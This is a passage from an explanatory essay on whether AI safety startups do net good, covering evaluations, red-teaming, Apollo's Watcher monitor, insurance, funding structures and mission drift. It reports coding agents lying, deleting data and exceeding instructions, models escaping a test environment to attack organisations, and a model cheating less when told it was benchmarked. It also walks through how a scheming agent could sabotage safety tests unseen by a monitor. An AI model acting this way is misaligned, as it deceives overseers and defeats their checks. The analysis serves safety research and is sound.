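# Founding an AI safety startup: whether it does good, and how commercial incentives affect safety research

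## Safety companies, their customers and their legal forms

An AI safety startup is a young company whose stated purpose is to reduce risks from advanced AI and that plans to fund itself through revenue and investment. Such companies sell tests of AI models, software for monitoring AI systems in use, protection against attackers, and insurance. People who worry about these risks disagree on whether founding such a company helps, and much of the disagreement is about who pays the company and what they can ask for in return.

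The founders mostly worry about misalignment and misuse. Misalignment is when an AI system pursues aims its developers did not intend, and perhaps hides this or resists correction. Misuse is when a person uses a system to do harm, such as breaking into a hospital's network or building a weapon. At the extreme, founders fear that AI systems will take control away from people altogether. Much milder cases have already occurred in ordinary business. Apollo Research is a company that tests AI models for deception and similar behaviour. *Apollo x Tailscale* (2026), the launch announcement for its monitoring software, describes coding agents that lie to their users, delete data and go far beyond their instructions. (An agent is an AI system that carries out a task of many steps on its own.) In *The case for AGI safety products*, Apollo's chief executive, Hobbhahn (2026), called such failures "baby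 versions" of ones that theorists had predicted.

Safety startups differ from both frontier labs and research nonprofits. Frontier labs such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind train the most capable models and earn their money from them. Anthropic, like a safety startup, gives safety as its reason for existing, but it sells capabilities, meaning what AI systems can do. A research nonprofit may do the same work as a safety startup, including the same tests on the same models, but it relies mainly on donations and has no owners expecting a return.

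Ordinary AI security vendors are harder to tell apart from safety startups. Kahn (2026), in *Geordie AI raises $30 million Series A to be 'air traffic control'*, reported on a vendor that oversees companies' AI agents, and a buyer might see little difference between its product and Apollo's software. Hobbhahn distinguishes safety startups by their product. It has to make a difference to the safety of AGI, by which he means systems that can competently run safety research projects that would take a human expert six months or more. Improving the product for customers also has to improve safety at the frontier, rather than divert work away from it. The founders' motives don't count in this test, so a vendor with no interest in extreme risks could pass it and a company whose staff worry about those risks could fail.

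### What they sell, and to whom

Evaluations are the most familiar product. An evaluator tests what a model can do, or what it tends to do given the chance, and reports to the lab that built it. Apollo does this for frontier labs. Red-teaming is an adversarial form of evaluation in which testers attack a model to find out how it fails, often with jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model past its restrictions. Gray Swan is a safety startup that does red-teaming.

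Apollo also sells Watcher, a monitoring product for businesses that have gone from one experimental agent to hundreds and cannot read every line of code the agents write. Monitors usually rely on a second AI model. This model may approve or block each action before the agent takes it, or it may read the whole record of what the agent did and grade how bad it was. Apollo Research's *AI Agent Monitoring* reports a trial of 16 language models as graders, using a scale from 1 to 10, across three datasets and five kinds of failure.

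Goodfire builds interpretability tools, which let developers look inside a model and work out how it reaches its outputs. Irregular works on security, which covers both how well a model can hack and how well a lab can protect the model from theft. Irregular's *Introducing Frontier AI Security* lists a study with the research institute RAND on protecting model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief would want to copy).

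Insurance is the newest of these. Fortune (2025) reported that the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) launched publicly in July 2025 with $15 million from investors including Anthropic cofounder Ben Mann. AIUC combines a standard for AI agents, an audit against that standard, and insurance for agents that pass.

AI labs are among the customers of safety companies. When Jacques Thibodeau, a safety researcher, asked in public whether he should found such a company, a reader asked who would buy from it. The reader pointed out that the labs have better tools and more money than any newcomer, and did not seem to be putting much effort into the problem themselves. But OpenAI cites Irregular's evaluations in the system cards (the technical descriptions published with a model) for o3, o4-mini and GPT-5, and in 2026 Apollo ran pilots in which it attacked the monitors that Anthropic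 and OpenAI put on their own coding agents. Labs also buy from companies without a safety mission. Alice, a commercial security firm, red-teams models for Anthropic, Google and Cohere. Dina (2026), in *Schwartz*, reported that Alice had raised $140 million, more than nine times AIUC's first round.

Businesses that deploy AI are a second group of customers, and their reasons for buying can be quite different. ElevenLabs, which sells AI voice agents, obtained AIUC's certificate and the insurance that goes with it. Its cofounder described this in InsurTech Insights' *ElevenLabs Secures AI Agent Insurance with AIUC-1 Certification* as a way to help companies deploy the agents at scale with confidence. The certificate therefore helps ElevenLabs sell its agents. The audit may well make them safer too, but the company is paying for faster adoption as much as for lower risk.

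Governments buy less, or at least less visibly. Irregular names the UK government as a partner in testing models' hacking abilities. The research organisation Apart (2024) mapped the possible market early on in *AI safety needs to scale, and here's how you can do it*. It expected regulators to need large-scale auditing and states to want ways to check that others keep to treaty limits on computing power.

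Some safety work has no buyer. Hobbhahn favours companies but would leave theoretical research and most AI governance work to nonprofits, because he expects market feedback to do harm there. Carol, writing in 2026 for the donation platform Manifund, suggests that founders choose their legal form by asking "who benefits from what I'm making, and can any of them pay?"

### Legal forms, and who can demand what

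A nonprofit has no owners. Its board must spend its money on its stated purpose, and nobody may take the surplus as profit. Donors can attach conditions to a grant and hold the founder to them, but they have more power through their ability to decline to give again, since Carol estimates that a nonprofit has to fundraise every 3 to 12 months. A nonprofit may charge customers but may not sell shares, so it cannot raise money against future profits. In return, US donors can deduct their gifts from taxable income. Carol calculates that this lets a donor in the 37% bracket give 59% more for the same after-tax cost (1 ÷ 0.63 is about 1.59).

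Many projects begin without a legal form of their own. A fiscal sponsor is an existing charity that receives donations for such a project, keeps the accounts and passes the money on. The founder directs the work, but the sponsor is responsible for the spending and can refuse it. The sponsor may also own what the project produces. For this reason, when Apollo left its sponsor to become a company in January 2026, it had to buy the intellectual property it wanted to take with it (Apollo Research, 2026).

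In an ordinary corporation, the shareholders elect the directors, who can dismiss the chief executive, even one who founded the company. While the founders hold most of the votes, they face little risk of dismissal, and the people they have to please are their customers. Safety companies tend to choose a variant called the public benefit corporation (PBC), whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose against the shareholders' returns. Carol, however, thinks the law provides few ways to make them put the purpose first.

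Founders who raise venture capital give specialised funds part of the ownership of their young company in return for money. Staff at the US securities regulator, the SEC, explain that founders more commonly hold common stock and outside investors preferred stock, with different voting and economic rights. The two sides negotiate these rights, and investors often ask for a seat on the board, a veto over selling the company or issuing new shares, and the right to get their money back before the founders receive anything.

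How investment funds make money matters as much as the contracts. Most of the companies a fund backs will return little, so a few have to become enormous. A safety company that settles at thirty employees and a steady profit may be doing excellent work but still disappoint its investors. Hobbhahn concedes that a lot of good safety research might be profitable on a small scale but never become a business that investors would back. Apart advises founders to take investment late, write bylaws and investor agreements heavily in their own favour, and hold off on rapid growth until the work that makes money also makes AI safer.

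Very young companies often raise their first money through a SAFE, or "simple agreement for future equity", instead of selling shares. The startup accelerator Y Combinator introduced the SAFE in late 2013. The investor pays now and receives shares later, usually when the company next sells shares at an agreed price. An investor who puts in $500,000 on the current standard form, with a cap that values the company at $10 million, gets at least 5% of the company when the SAFE converts. If new investors buy 20% in the same round, the 5% shrinks to 4%, and founders who held the other 95% are left with 76%.

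The holder of a SAFE can demand very little from the company until the SAFE converts into shares. The SEC's *Investor Bulletin* of May 2017 warns that a SAFE confers no current ownership and no votes of the kind that common stock carries. It is also not a loan, unlike a convertible note, which the company owes until the debt converts into shares. If the company earns enough never to raise money again, and nobody buys it, the investor may end up with nothing. Investors therefore have little legal power over a founder who has issued only SAFEs. The pressure on the founder comes from the next funding round, because SAFEs suit companies that grow fast and keep raising money, and the founder has to convince the next investors that the company is one of them.

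### What "net positive" means

A safety company is net positive if, even after counting the harms it causes, it leaves the world safer than it would have been otherwise.

R₀ is hard to estimate because it depends on what would happen without the company. Its engineers would work somewhere else, perhaps on safety at a lab, and a rival might sell much the same product six months later. R₁ has to include acceleration, if the company's work speeds up AI capabilities, and safety-washing, if a lab uses the company's tests to look responsible without reducing any risk.

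People often mistake two weaker claims for this one. The first is that the company is harmless, meaning that R₁ is no higher than R₀, which is true even of a company that changes nothing. The second is that customers find the product useful. Suppose a monitoring tool removes 2 units of risk, but a competitor's tool would have removed 1.5 of them anyway. The company's own contribution is a reduction of half a unit. If the tool also persuades its buyers to deploy riskier agents sooner, and that adds 1 unit, the company has made the world less safe even though every customer is satisfied. Real products can also both reduce and add risk. In 2026, a flaw in the test environment that Irregular supplied to labs let AI models reach the internet, where some attacked real organisations, according to The Record and to ITPro's *AI testing firm Irregular the source of ‘misconfigurations’*.

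A safety company can also be net positive without mattering much, since "net positive" describes only the direction of its impact. Lukas Petersson of Andon Labs, another young safety company, wrote in January 2025 that impact is magnitude times direction.

It is hard to settle even whether a safety startup does more good than harm. *What Makes an AI Startup “Net Positive” for Safety?* (Thibodeau, April 2025) describes three years of going back and forth on the question. People in the field object that an evaluations company would do the labs' work for them, improve their reputations, and produce nothing that works on a superintelligence. They say that jailbreaks will "just get solved at some point" and that automating safety research sounds like capabilities research under another name. Sometimes the same person gave Thibodeau the opposite opinion a month later.

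These objections are compatible because each concerns a different unknown. One depends on a technical forecast of whether tests of today's models will help with far stronger ones. Another depends on a guess about R₀, in this case whether someone else would have fixed jailbreaks. The worry about automated research concerns acceleration, and also whether a founder who promises to avoid capabilities work will keep that promise once breaking it becomes profitable. None of the answers is known, and changing one's mind about just one of them can reverse one's judgment of the whole company.

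Thibodeau saw three options: found no company, found one that avoids the important problems, or trust one's intuition and found the controversial one. His own project, Coordinal Research, which aimed to automate safety research, had started as a startup. By then it was leaning towards nonprofit status, though he was still unsure that this was right.

The replies split as he had predicted. One commenter wrote that every for-profit started by safety-conscious people had so far been net negative, then limited the claim to general-purpose frontier labs. Another considered companies working on interpretability, evaluations and security net positive and called Anthropic debatable. A third, habryka, thought being net positive was a low bar, which almost any technology startup run by reasonable people can clear by avoiding harm and helping a little. He considered it "a very different question" how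 to build a company that is substantially positive for safety.

Arguments like these have led to three positions. Supporters of founding companies argue that in some fields customers will pay for work that also reduces extreme risks, and that revenue and investment let this work grow faster than donations would. Opponents argue that selling safety shifts the work towards what customers want, or speeds up the development it was meant to make safe. A third group argues that a new organisation should start as a nonprofit, rely on donations while it finds out what reduces risk, and take on customers and investors only afterwards, if at all.

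## The case for founding safety companies

Apollo's chief executive, Hobbhahn, makes the most careful argument for founding safety companies. He thinks a safety company is a good idea if and only if what customers pay for is close enough to what reduces extreme risk. If the two are far apart, he considers the company an actively bad idea, because the need for revenue will pull it towards less useful work.

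He says such a company should sell "AGI safety products". These must be profitable and speed up safety more than capabilities, and there must be a clear reason to expect them to work on AGI as well as on today's systems. He expects to find such products in the technical fields where safety startups already work, from evaluations to computer security. He draws a comparison with solar power, which belonged in universities while the obstacles were scientific and in companies once the obstacles were manufacturing and adoption.

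Lysander Mawby and Josh Landes make a broader and more confident case in *AI Safety Needs Startups* (2026), written for BlueDot Impact, which runs AI safety courses. Most people who argue this way have a stake in the conclusion. Hobbhahn runs a safety company and Mawby is building one.

### Transfer to more powerful systems

A company can only sell tools for the AI systems its customers have now, so the case for founding one depends on whether those tools will help with later systems. Hobbhahn expects the systems that automate AI research to be transformers, the neural-network design behind today's language models. He expects developers to train them much as they do now, first on huge amounts of data and then by trial and error on longer and longer tasks. He allows for breakthroughs in memory and in learning after deployment, but doesn't think they will change the basic approach.

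If he is right, much carries over. Software for running evaluations depends little on a model's design, and the same is true of most security measures. Some interpretability methods would also carry over, at least in part. Monitoring is harder because many monitors read the model's chain of thought, the reasoning text it writes before acting, and future models may reason in ways that people can't read. Hobbhahn responds that agents will still have to interact with other software through English and code for some time, which a monitor can read.

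This is easier to believe if AGI is close, since there is less time for a new design to replace the current one. Hobbhahn (2026) reported in *On Testifying on Misaligned AI in the U.S. Senate* that Claude was leading 26% of Anthropic's internal AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. But automated researchers might also find a new design sooner.

Models with the same design can still behave quite differently, and the recent evidence on behaviour is less encouraging. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the British government's AI Security Institute, reports that several properties that let monitors catch misbehaviour are weakening. Apollo Research's *Apollo Update May 2026* moved evaluations down to second place in the company's research agenda, on the grounds that they can't predict what the next generation of models will do. So evaluation results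 go out of date when the model changes, even if the software for running the evaluation lasts for years.

In *There Should Be More Alignment-Driven Startups*, the consultancy AE Studio takes seriously the worry that techniques may fail on larger models, but doesn't think it is a reason to stop. Researchers can probably detect such a failure, and demonstrating it would persuade more people than a theoretical argument. Further work might also make a failed idea succeed at scale. However, a footnote warns that progress which looks continuous may hide an abrupt change, after which techniques stop working. The failure might then come too late to be a useful warning.

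Hobbhahn says his argument shouldn't convince researchers who think safety first requires advances in theory, such as agent foundations, the mathematical study of what goals and agents are. This is because the argument assumes that today's practical work will carry over to later AI systems. He finds it less clear that the argument holds for superintelligence, so people who mainly worry about systems far beyond AGI should also give it less weight.

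### Transfer from common failures to rare ones

Most customers want agents that don't leak private data and resist jailbreaks. Far fewer have a reason to pay to find out whether a lab's unreleased model is scheming (hiding its aims from the people overseeing it). Hobbhahn grants that in many ways these problems don't overlap.

He sees two exceptions. Sometimes the hard part is developing the method, and a working interpretability technique or well-calibrated monitor is then easy to apply to a different kind of failure. In other cases the solution to a common problem also helps with a rare one. Companies restrict access to their systems to keep out thieves and dishonest employees, and the same restrictions limit a misaligned model. Commercial problems are better for developing these methods and solutions because they supply many more examples. Leaked passwords are common, so a team can change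 its tool and soon see whether the change worked.

The argument is more convincing for access controls than for monitors. Not having the password to a server is an obstacle for a model whatever its goals, although a capable model may find a way around it. But a monitor has to detect that something is wrong, and practice on ordinary mistakes probably won't help it much if dangerous systems make few such mistakes and seem competent and helpful until it matters.

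### Feedback from customers

Mawby and Landes write that "revenue is a reality check." In their view, a research group can carry on for years by persuading grantmakers and other researchers that its work matters, whereas a company soon finds out if nobody wants its product. They think even failure has an advantage, because other people can see a bankruptcy and learn from it, while research that nobody uses disappears quietly. *Why AI Safety should be for-profit?* quotes a comment by Dave Orr, who says that nonprofits seldom get feedback because their funding comes in yearly cycles.

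Hobbhahn cares more about data than about sales. A company whose software runs inside other businesses sees real failures in numbers that outside researchers would struggle to collect, and it can test its methods on those failures.

Sales are weaker evidence. Mawby and Landes begin their BlueDot essay by saying that markets are "terrible at pricing safety". If so, poor sales could mean either that a product is useless or that it protects against something buyers don't yet fear. In its essay, AE Studio recommends customers as a feedback signal for people who can't tell whether they are making progress on the whole problem, but concedes that this feedback reflects society's perception of reality rather than reality itself.

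In *AI Safety as a YC Startup*, Petersson says the problems he cares about are mostly in the future, so it is very hard to know whether he has made something people want. His startup, Andon, had revenue three weeks after its first idea didn't work out and it changed direction. He says it had found a customer to build things for but was to some extent still looking for a concrete idea.

A company can therefore learn from its customers whether its tool is reliable and whether people will tolerate using it, but very little about dangers that no customer has encountered. This argument should carry little weight with anyone who thinks the worst risks are of that kind.

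### Money for automated research

Mawby and Landes cite an estimate that venture capitalists invested about $190 billion in AI in 2025. Flapping Airplanes, a young AI company, raised $180 million in a single round, about as much as some of the largest AI safety grantmakers give in a year. They add that a company with a good business case can look for another investor if one loses interest, while a nonprofit depends on a handful of funders. A company can also offer engineers shares.

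Those sums are for AI in general, and investors won't necessarily put as much into safety. Companies that sell oversight of AI agents make a fairer comparison. Asymptote Labs raised $5.5 million, and a rival, Straiker, raised $64 million in June (Stanciuc, 2026, *Asymptote Labs raises $5.5M to track and control what AI agents do*).

Hobbhahn wants this kind of money for computing power for automated systems that design, run and improve evaluations, or that attack models and monitor agents, with people doing less and less of the work. In January 2026 these systems still needed too much human help to grow just by adding computers. He still expected that someone could spend $10–100 million on computing for automated safety work in 2026 or 2027. He would like donors to pay for some of it, but he guesses that investors move much faster on average. Apollo Research has since made it a goal to work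 out how to turn a sum of that size into extremely good monitors for coding agents, so whether the money would buy that much safety is still a research question.

*There Should Be More Alignment-Driven Startups* predicts that many billions may go into alignment research over the next decade. If philanthropists provide much of that money, founders will have less need for investors. Hobbhahn himself says ordinary companies would struggle to build good safety products because people who understand AGI safety, and their ideas, are in short supply. To the extent that this shortage limits the whole field, more computing power will help less than he hopes, and people who think ideas are the main shortage have little reason to accept an investor's terms.

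### Reaching people who don't read papers

Mawby and Landes see much of the value of a safety product in the fact that a company's head of security can buy monitoring software without reading papers on deceptive AI or believing in extreme risks. They compare AI to card payments. All card fraud eventually reaches a bank, but shops, payment processors and card networks can stop some of it earlier, and nobody would leave prevention to the banks alone. Similarly, a request to an AI application passes through filters and monitoring software as well as the model, and each can catch problems. They also argue that governments can require a safety measure more easily once companies can buy it.

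Apollo Research has worked hard to make its monitor, Watcher, easy to adopt. *Watcher is now self-serve* announced that anyone could install it for free in under a minute. The announcement cites a 2025 survey by the security company Snyk in which 80% of developers said they bypass their employer's rules on AI code security. Apollo concluded that people will get round any protection that slows them down, so Watcher approves routine actions without asking. According to Apollo's *Reducing the risk of misaligned AI*, Apollo now monitors trillions of tokens (short pieces of text) a month.

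Mawby and Landes also cite historical examples. Volvo developed the three-point seatbelt and gave away the patent, and WhatsApp brought end-to-end encryption to billions of people by adding an existing technique to its app. Cloudflare began by delivering web content quickly and came to make security decisions for much of the internet. These are good examples of what a company can do once it has a large market position, but they are weaker evidence for founding a safety startup, which has to win that position first. Cloudflare won its position with a product that wasn't about safety.

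One commenter on *The case for AGI safety products* would advise founders to start with whatever sells. A year later, with more money and a large team, they could build the safer product. Mission-driven founders would have to trust themselves to return to the safer product once the first one was selling.

Wide distribution matters less if the danger begins inside a lab. A model that a lab uses only for its own research never passes through a bank's or a retailer's monitoring software. Hobbhahn himself thinks safety work can do the most at the AGI companies, and treats protection elsewhere as an additional layer. For someone who expects people to lose control of AI through an unreleased model, a safety product is useful only if the labs will use it.

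### How large the market could become

As AI takes over more of the economy's work, the people overseeing it will need tools to keep it safe. Hobbhahn compares this need with IT security, which he estimates is about 5–10% the size of the IT market. At that ratio, every $1 trillion spent on AI would bring $50–100 billion in safety spending. He presents this as a plausible outcome, not a forecast. The share could be much lower if alignment turns out to be easy, or much higher if AI becomes very capable and only a lack of safety limits its use.

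*Why AI Safety should be for-profit?* points out that IT security grew because breaches became expensive, and companies such as CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks emerged to prevent them. The essay argues that the same pattern is beginning in AI. Character.AI, for instance, announced new safety features for its chatbots only after families sued over teenagers' deaths.

But a company survives a breach and can pay to prevent the next one. A catastrophe would mostly harm people other than the buyer, and there might be no chance to prevent another. Spending on AI safety could therefore reach 10% of the market and still go almost entirely to preventing data leaks and file deletions. The labs may also take much of the business, since Anthropic and OpenAI already monitor their own coding agents.

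Asymptote's business illustrates the gap. As Stanciuc describes it, the company gives away a tool that records what agents do and charges for a platform that can block risky actions such as data leaks. Its founders came from a company that fights social engineering, in which attackers trick people into giving them access. None of this requires a belief in extreme risk. Hobbhahn replies that companies without that concern will respond to failures after they happen, while the worst ones have to be prevented before anyone has seen them. (Whether such companies would build much the same product anyway is a separate dispute.)

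Safety work can also make AI more useful, which is another reason to expect demand for it. Researchers call the extra cost of building a safe system, compared with an equally capable unsafe one, the "alignment tax". *The case for a negative alignment tax*, by AE Studio, argues that this tax may increasingly be negative. If a technique makes a system both safer and better at its job, developers will adopt it out of self-interest, and a company can sell it without persuading anybody about extreme risks. *Alignment can be the “Military-Grade Engineering” of AI*, also by AE Studio, compares alignment to the F-16 fighter, whose designers were at first dismissed as naive by military leaders.

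AE Studio supports this with a survey of more than a hundred grant-funded alignment researchers. About 65% disagreed that advancing capabilities and doing alignment research are mutually exclusive, and about 70% disagreed that researchers should avoid alignment work that might also advance capabilities. The survey shows what researchers find acceptable, but not that any particular technique improves capabilities enough to offset the overhead it adds. A commenter on the same essay described an agent that considers the ethical consequences of its actions as well as their cost. The extra check takes slightly longer, so its alignment tax is small but positive.

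The idea of a negative tax also makes it harder to dismiss the worry that safety products accelerate AI. In a comment on Hobbhahn's essay, someone considering building monitors asked whether "safety monitors" might in practice just make AI reliable enough for more commercial use. Someone from Apollo replied that good monitors would probably make AI applications more capable, but thought they were very unlikely to push the frontier, since hundreds of people already work on that full-time. Readers who think unreliability is one of the few things slowing AI down will find little reassurance in this, and will count a negative tax against the product.

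### A company that monitors coding agents

Hobbhahn considers monitoring the most obvious candidate for an AGI safety product, though he added in January 2026 that nobody had yet verified this in practice. Apollo's Watcher provides an example for working through the argument.

Suppose an engineer asks a coding agent to fix a failing test, and the agent tries to change the company's live database. Watcher, a monitor for coding agents, compares the action with the engineer's request, blocks it and gives a reason. It also reviews the whole session for incidents such as data sent to the wrong place. According to Apollo Research's *Watcher*, flagged sessions become test cases. Before changing the monitor, a team can replay old sessions to see whether the new version would have caught failures earlier or raised fewer false alarms.

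Apollo learns a lot this way. Watcher checked for more than twenty kinds of failure at launch, and Apollo has now identified more than forty by studying tens of thousands of real transcripts. Many are engineering failures, such as an agent editing the wrong file, and the same software can help catch both these and security failures. One team does the monitoring research and another builds the product, and Apollo publishes findings so that AGI companies can improve their own monitors. But customers can limit what Apollo learns. The free version sends sessions to Apollo's cloud for grading, while businesses can choose to run everything on their own machines, and those with the most sensitive code are presumably the most likely to do so.

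Suppose a lab asks a future agent with hidden aims to write safety tests for the next model, and the agent wants those tests to miss something. It writes tidy code that deletes nothing and leaks nothing, but it leaves out one important case. A monitor could read every line and find no dangerous command to block. Watcher's experience would help only if the monitor understood the task well enough to notice the missing case.

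It would also need practice against deliberate concealment, which customers' data may not provide. A session becomes a test case only if a monitor or person flags it, so an agent that fooled them all would produce no test cases. Even if a few such sessions were included, they would hardly affect the results. In a test set of 1,000 ordinary failures and one act of sabotage, a monitor that caught 950 of the ordinary failures but missed the sabotage would score 950. One that caught 940 and the sabotage would score 941, so a customer would probably choose the first.

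Red-teaming can fill part of this gap, because testers can play an agent trying to get past the monitor. They would need to think of the tricks a more capable system would use. If they have a current model play the agent, its behaviour may depend on whether it believes it is being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a task with a tempting opportunity to cheat. The model cheated in 34% of attempts, but in only 7% when the prompt included a line saying that the task belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour. The previous version's rates were 57% and 53%. The work took a couple of days, and peralice calls it very tentative.

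If the effect is real, companies with customers have an advantage over laboratories that rely on artificial tests. An agent doing an engineer's ordinary work has less reason to suspect a test, so its record may show more accurately how it normally behaves. But an agent that Watcher has just blocked, with an explanation, has good reason to think it is being monitored. It may then behave well while the monitor is running, which is useful but reveals little about what it would do elsewhere.

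Finally, the lab has to use what the company has learned. Apollo Research's pilots with Anthropic and OpenAI offer at least one way for its findings to reach a lab, and Apollo is now working with OpenAI to fix the weaknesses it found.

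## The case against selling safety

Critics of safety startups have five main objections, three of which concern selling. Customers pay for what helps them now, which may have little to do with extreme risks. A company that pursues revenue can gradually abandon its purpose. People who take powerful AI seriously are unusually well placed to profit from it, so the hope of profit draws them towards building it. A charity that gave the same work away would mostly avoid these three problems. The other two objections also apply to charities and government institutes. Making AI more reliable may help labs move faster, and outside safety work may make labs look more careful than they are.

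### Customers pay for what helps them now

The first objection is that selling safety distorts an organization's incentives. In a passage quoted in *Why AI Safety should be for-profit?*, Kat Woods, who gives career advice to people entering AI safety, writes that nonprofits "slightly distort your incentives" and that for-profits "massively distort" them. Customers usually want a purchase to improve their own lives soon, and don't care whether it makes the world better. Donors also make mistakes, but a donor who funds the wrong safety project was at least trying to pick the right one, while a bank that buys monitoring software is trying to protect itself.

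Woods adds that going fast in the wrong direction doesn't matter. Petersson of Andon Labs treats impact as magnitude times direction, so a startup whose direction is zero has no impact, however large it grows. If the direction is negative, every extra dollar and engineer adds to the harm. On this view, investors' money, the main attraction of a startup, is worth having only once the founder is confident about the direction, and customers can't provide that confidence.

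The need for revenue can also lead a safety startup to keep good research private. A commenter on *There Should Be More Alignment-Driven Startups*, who works at an AI startup, expected that the labs might soon be desperate for alignment techniques and experienced staff. If so, investors in a safety startup would be most likely to get their money back if a lab bought the company. The startup would then have a reason not to share its discoveries, and a technique that only one lab has protects only that lab's models. The commenter thought founders could handle this about as well as other startups handle giving away their software.

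The best reply is that what customers want can change, and governments can change it. Besides the lawsuits against Character.AI, *Why AI Safety should be for-profit?* cites Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI. Around New Year 2026, Grok produced more than 4.4 million images in nine days, 1.8 million of them sexualised depictions of women. At first xAI sent journalists an automated reply accusing them of lying. After California's attorney general opened an investigation, the company added technical restrictions and limited image generation to paying subscribers.

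The example only partly supports the reply. Legal pressure did change what xAI was willing to put effort into, but critics said the company was now charging for the abuse. The pressure also came only after millions of images had been made. Someone selling protection against an AI system that escapes human control depends on lawmakers acting before the first case.

AE Studio answers differently in its essay, arguing that founders can choose whom they depend on. It agrees that entrepreneurs will focus on whatever their investors focus on, so it wants investors who will wait for ambitious technical bets to pay off. In 2024 it was still trying to build that group of investors. But even patient investors don't solve the problem Woods describes, because the company still needs customers.

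### Drift by small steps

The second objection is that even a founder who accepts the first, and plans to sell only products that reduce extreme risks, won't keep to that plan. Hobbhahn, who favours safety companies, gives the clearest account of this failure in *The case for AGI safety products*. He calls it "getting pulled sideways" and gives three examples.

Commercial incentives can draw a company away from safety work in several ways. An organisation may sell safety evaluations to labs that also want two more profitable products: evaluations of what their models can do, and training environments, which are simulated tasks where a model practises and receives a score. A company may build safety monitors and find that customers will pay more to use them to analyse how capable their agents are. Or a company may make safety tools for labs, find too few labs to sustain the business, and start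 making different products for ordinary businesses, with no clear reason to think this work will help with more powerful systems.

An evaluation and a training environment have much the same parts: a task, a simulated place to do it, and a rule for scoring the result. A lab can read the score to learn about the model, or it can use the score to adjust the model and repeat the task thousands of times, which makes the model better at the task. A company that has built an evaluation has therefore done most of the work of building a training environment, and its customer is already asking for one.

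There is also a reasonable argument for each step. Selling training environments helps the company grow, which increases its safety budget. Building monitors for ordinary failures teaches the team to build better monitors in general. Hobbhahn thinks both arguments can be true, but that it is really hard to tell when they are. He personally worries about motivated reasoning, which means finding good arguments for what one already wants to do.

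Suppose a company starts with ten people, all working on safety. It takes on capabilities contracts, and three years later it has fourteen people on safety and forty on capabilities. The founder can truthfully say that the contracts paid for four more safety researchers. Whether the company still does more good than harm depends on how the other forty affect the pace of AI development, which its accounts won't show. By then it would also be hard to return to doing only safety work, because some of the investors came in for the contracts and most of the staff were hired only for capabilities work. *Why AI Safety should be for-profit?* quotes a comment in which Hobbhahn warned that a series of such rationalisations can lead a company into "nasty path dependencies."

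Apollo's move from testing labs' models to selling Watcher is fairly close to his examples. The case for Watcher, that its lessons carry over to frontier systems, is the kind of argument he warns about. To settle the matter, an outsider would have to look at how Apollo's staff spend their time and which of their findings the labs use, rather than at how good the argument sounds.

Hobbhahn replies that founders who care about the mission can hold a company to it, whereas people who only want profit wouldn't try. That is a good reason to prefer founders who care, but a weaker reason to expect the company not to drift from its mission, because these founders, unlike people who only want profit, need to believe that a profitable decision is also good for safety.

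Other supporters of startups defend mission drift. They say that a first mission can be a mistake, and that the need for revenue forces a company to change course or close. A commenter on Hobbhahn's essay similarly pointed out that many successful startups changed direction at least once before they found the idea that worked.

Losing sales corrects mistakes that customers can notice. If a monitor is so slow that engineers switch it off, lost sales will push the company to build a better one. But lost sales will also push a company to stop working on a real danger that nobody will pay to prevent. The two cases look much the same from inside the company, because in both the founder gives up something that isn't selling for something that is.

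### Who gets drawn into building powerful AI

Drift is a problem for companies that started with a good product. The third objection is about which products safety-minded founders will choose in the first place. Habryka raised it in a comment on *What Makes an AI Startup “Net Positive” for Safety?*, while defending startups in general. In Habryka's view, the harmful startups are a very small group that try to create very powerful AGI or to speed up research done by AI.

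People who worry about AI are unusually likely to found companies that build the technology they fear, because they expect it to arrive and most people don't. In business, believing something important that others don't yet believe is an advantage. Someone who thinks AI will transform the world within ten years will see a great deal of money in training AI systems to do research, where someone who thinks AI is a fad will see none. So when people who worry about AI look for the most profitable use of what they know, they often end up building what they were afraid of.

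A critic of *AI safety undervalues founders*, an essay that calls for more people to start safety organisations, said the central examples of founders in AI safety were surely the people behind OpenAI, Anthropic and arguably DeepMind. The critic predicted that young people encouraged to found something in "AI safety" would usually end up building training environments vaguely connected to safety and selling them to the big labs.

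The essay's author, who has worked on the research training programme MATS, replied that only two startups of this kind were known to have come out of AI safety, Mechanize and Calaveras, compared with about 150 organisations that promote safety. This comparison is less reassuring than it looks, because the author's examples of successful safety organisations include many nonprofits and training programmes, which don't choose products by how well they sell. The critic also pointed out that training environments had only recently become highly profitable, so there had been little time to found such companies, and offered to bet that many more would appear within a year or two.

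Counting organisations also ignores their size. If 150 organisations each removed one unit of risk and a single lab with the same origins added 200, together they would increase risk by 50 units. Habryka's argument matters even if only a few founders give in to the temptation, as long as those few are very successful.

*AI safety undervalues founders* argues that founders should get more support, partly because the people most alert to catastrophic risk tend to be sceptical, cautious and interested in theory, and these qualities don't win over investors. This point also helps the critics. If it is right, the founders who raise large sums will tend to be less worried about catastrophic risk than others in the AI safety community.

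A commenter on Thibodeau's post went much further than Habryka, calling "every single one" of the for-profits founded by safety-conscious people net negative. Thibodeau had suggested that safety-conscious people give up too easily when they try to think of a good startup. The commenter replied that they were starting too many companies, and that even the median idea somebody believed to be net positive was net negative.

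The commenter retreated to the claim that every general-purpose frontier AI company had been net negative, and added that narrow companies with almost no chance of accelerating AGI were probably net positive if they provided a useful service. Another reader then cited Haize Labs and Gray Swan, two startups that work on making models resist jailbreaks, as companies doing great work.

After the commenter's retreat, most of the claim no longer applies to safety startups. A small red-teaming company doesn't train frontier models, so a founder can learn little about it from the record of companies that do. The warning about acceleration still applies if the company's work speeds up the labs that buy it. The commenter never withdrew the remark about the median idea, but gave no separate evidence for it.

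Someone in the same discussion suggested that a startup could reduce the temptation by selling another party the right to buy the whole company for $1 billion, so that its owners would gain nothing by making it worth more than that. But the holder of that right would gain from any value above $1 billion, and would have the same reason as any investor to want a giant company. Nonprofits can also be attracted to powerful AI. OpenAI began as a nonprofit in 2015 and created a for-profit subsidiary four years later.

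### Removing the brake

The fourth objection applies even to a founder who resists commercial pressure and builds a tool that works. Some critics think AI's unreliability currently protects people, because businesses hesitate to give important work to agents that invent facts and delete files. This hesitation, they argue, slows the spread of AI, reduces what labs earn from it, and gives everyone else more time to prepare. A company that fixes these failures would speed up adoption and shorten that time.

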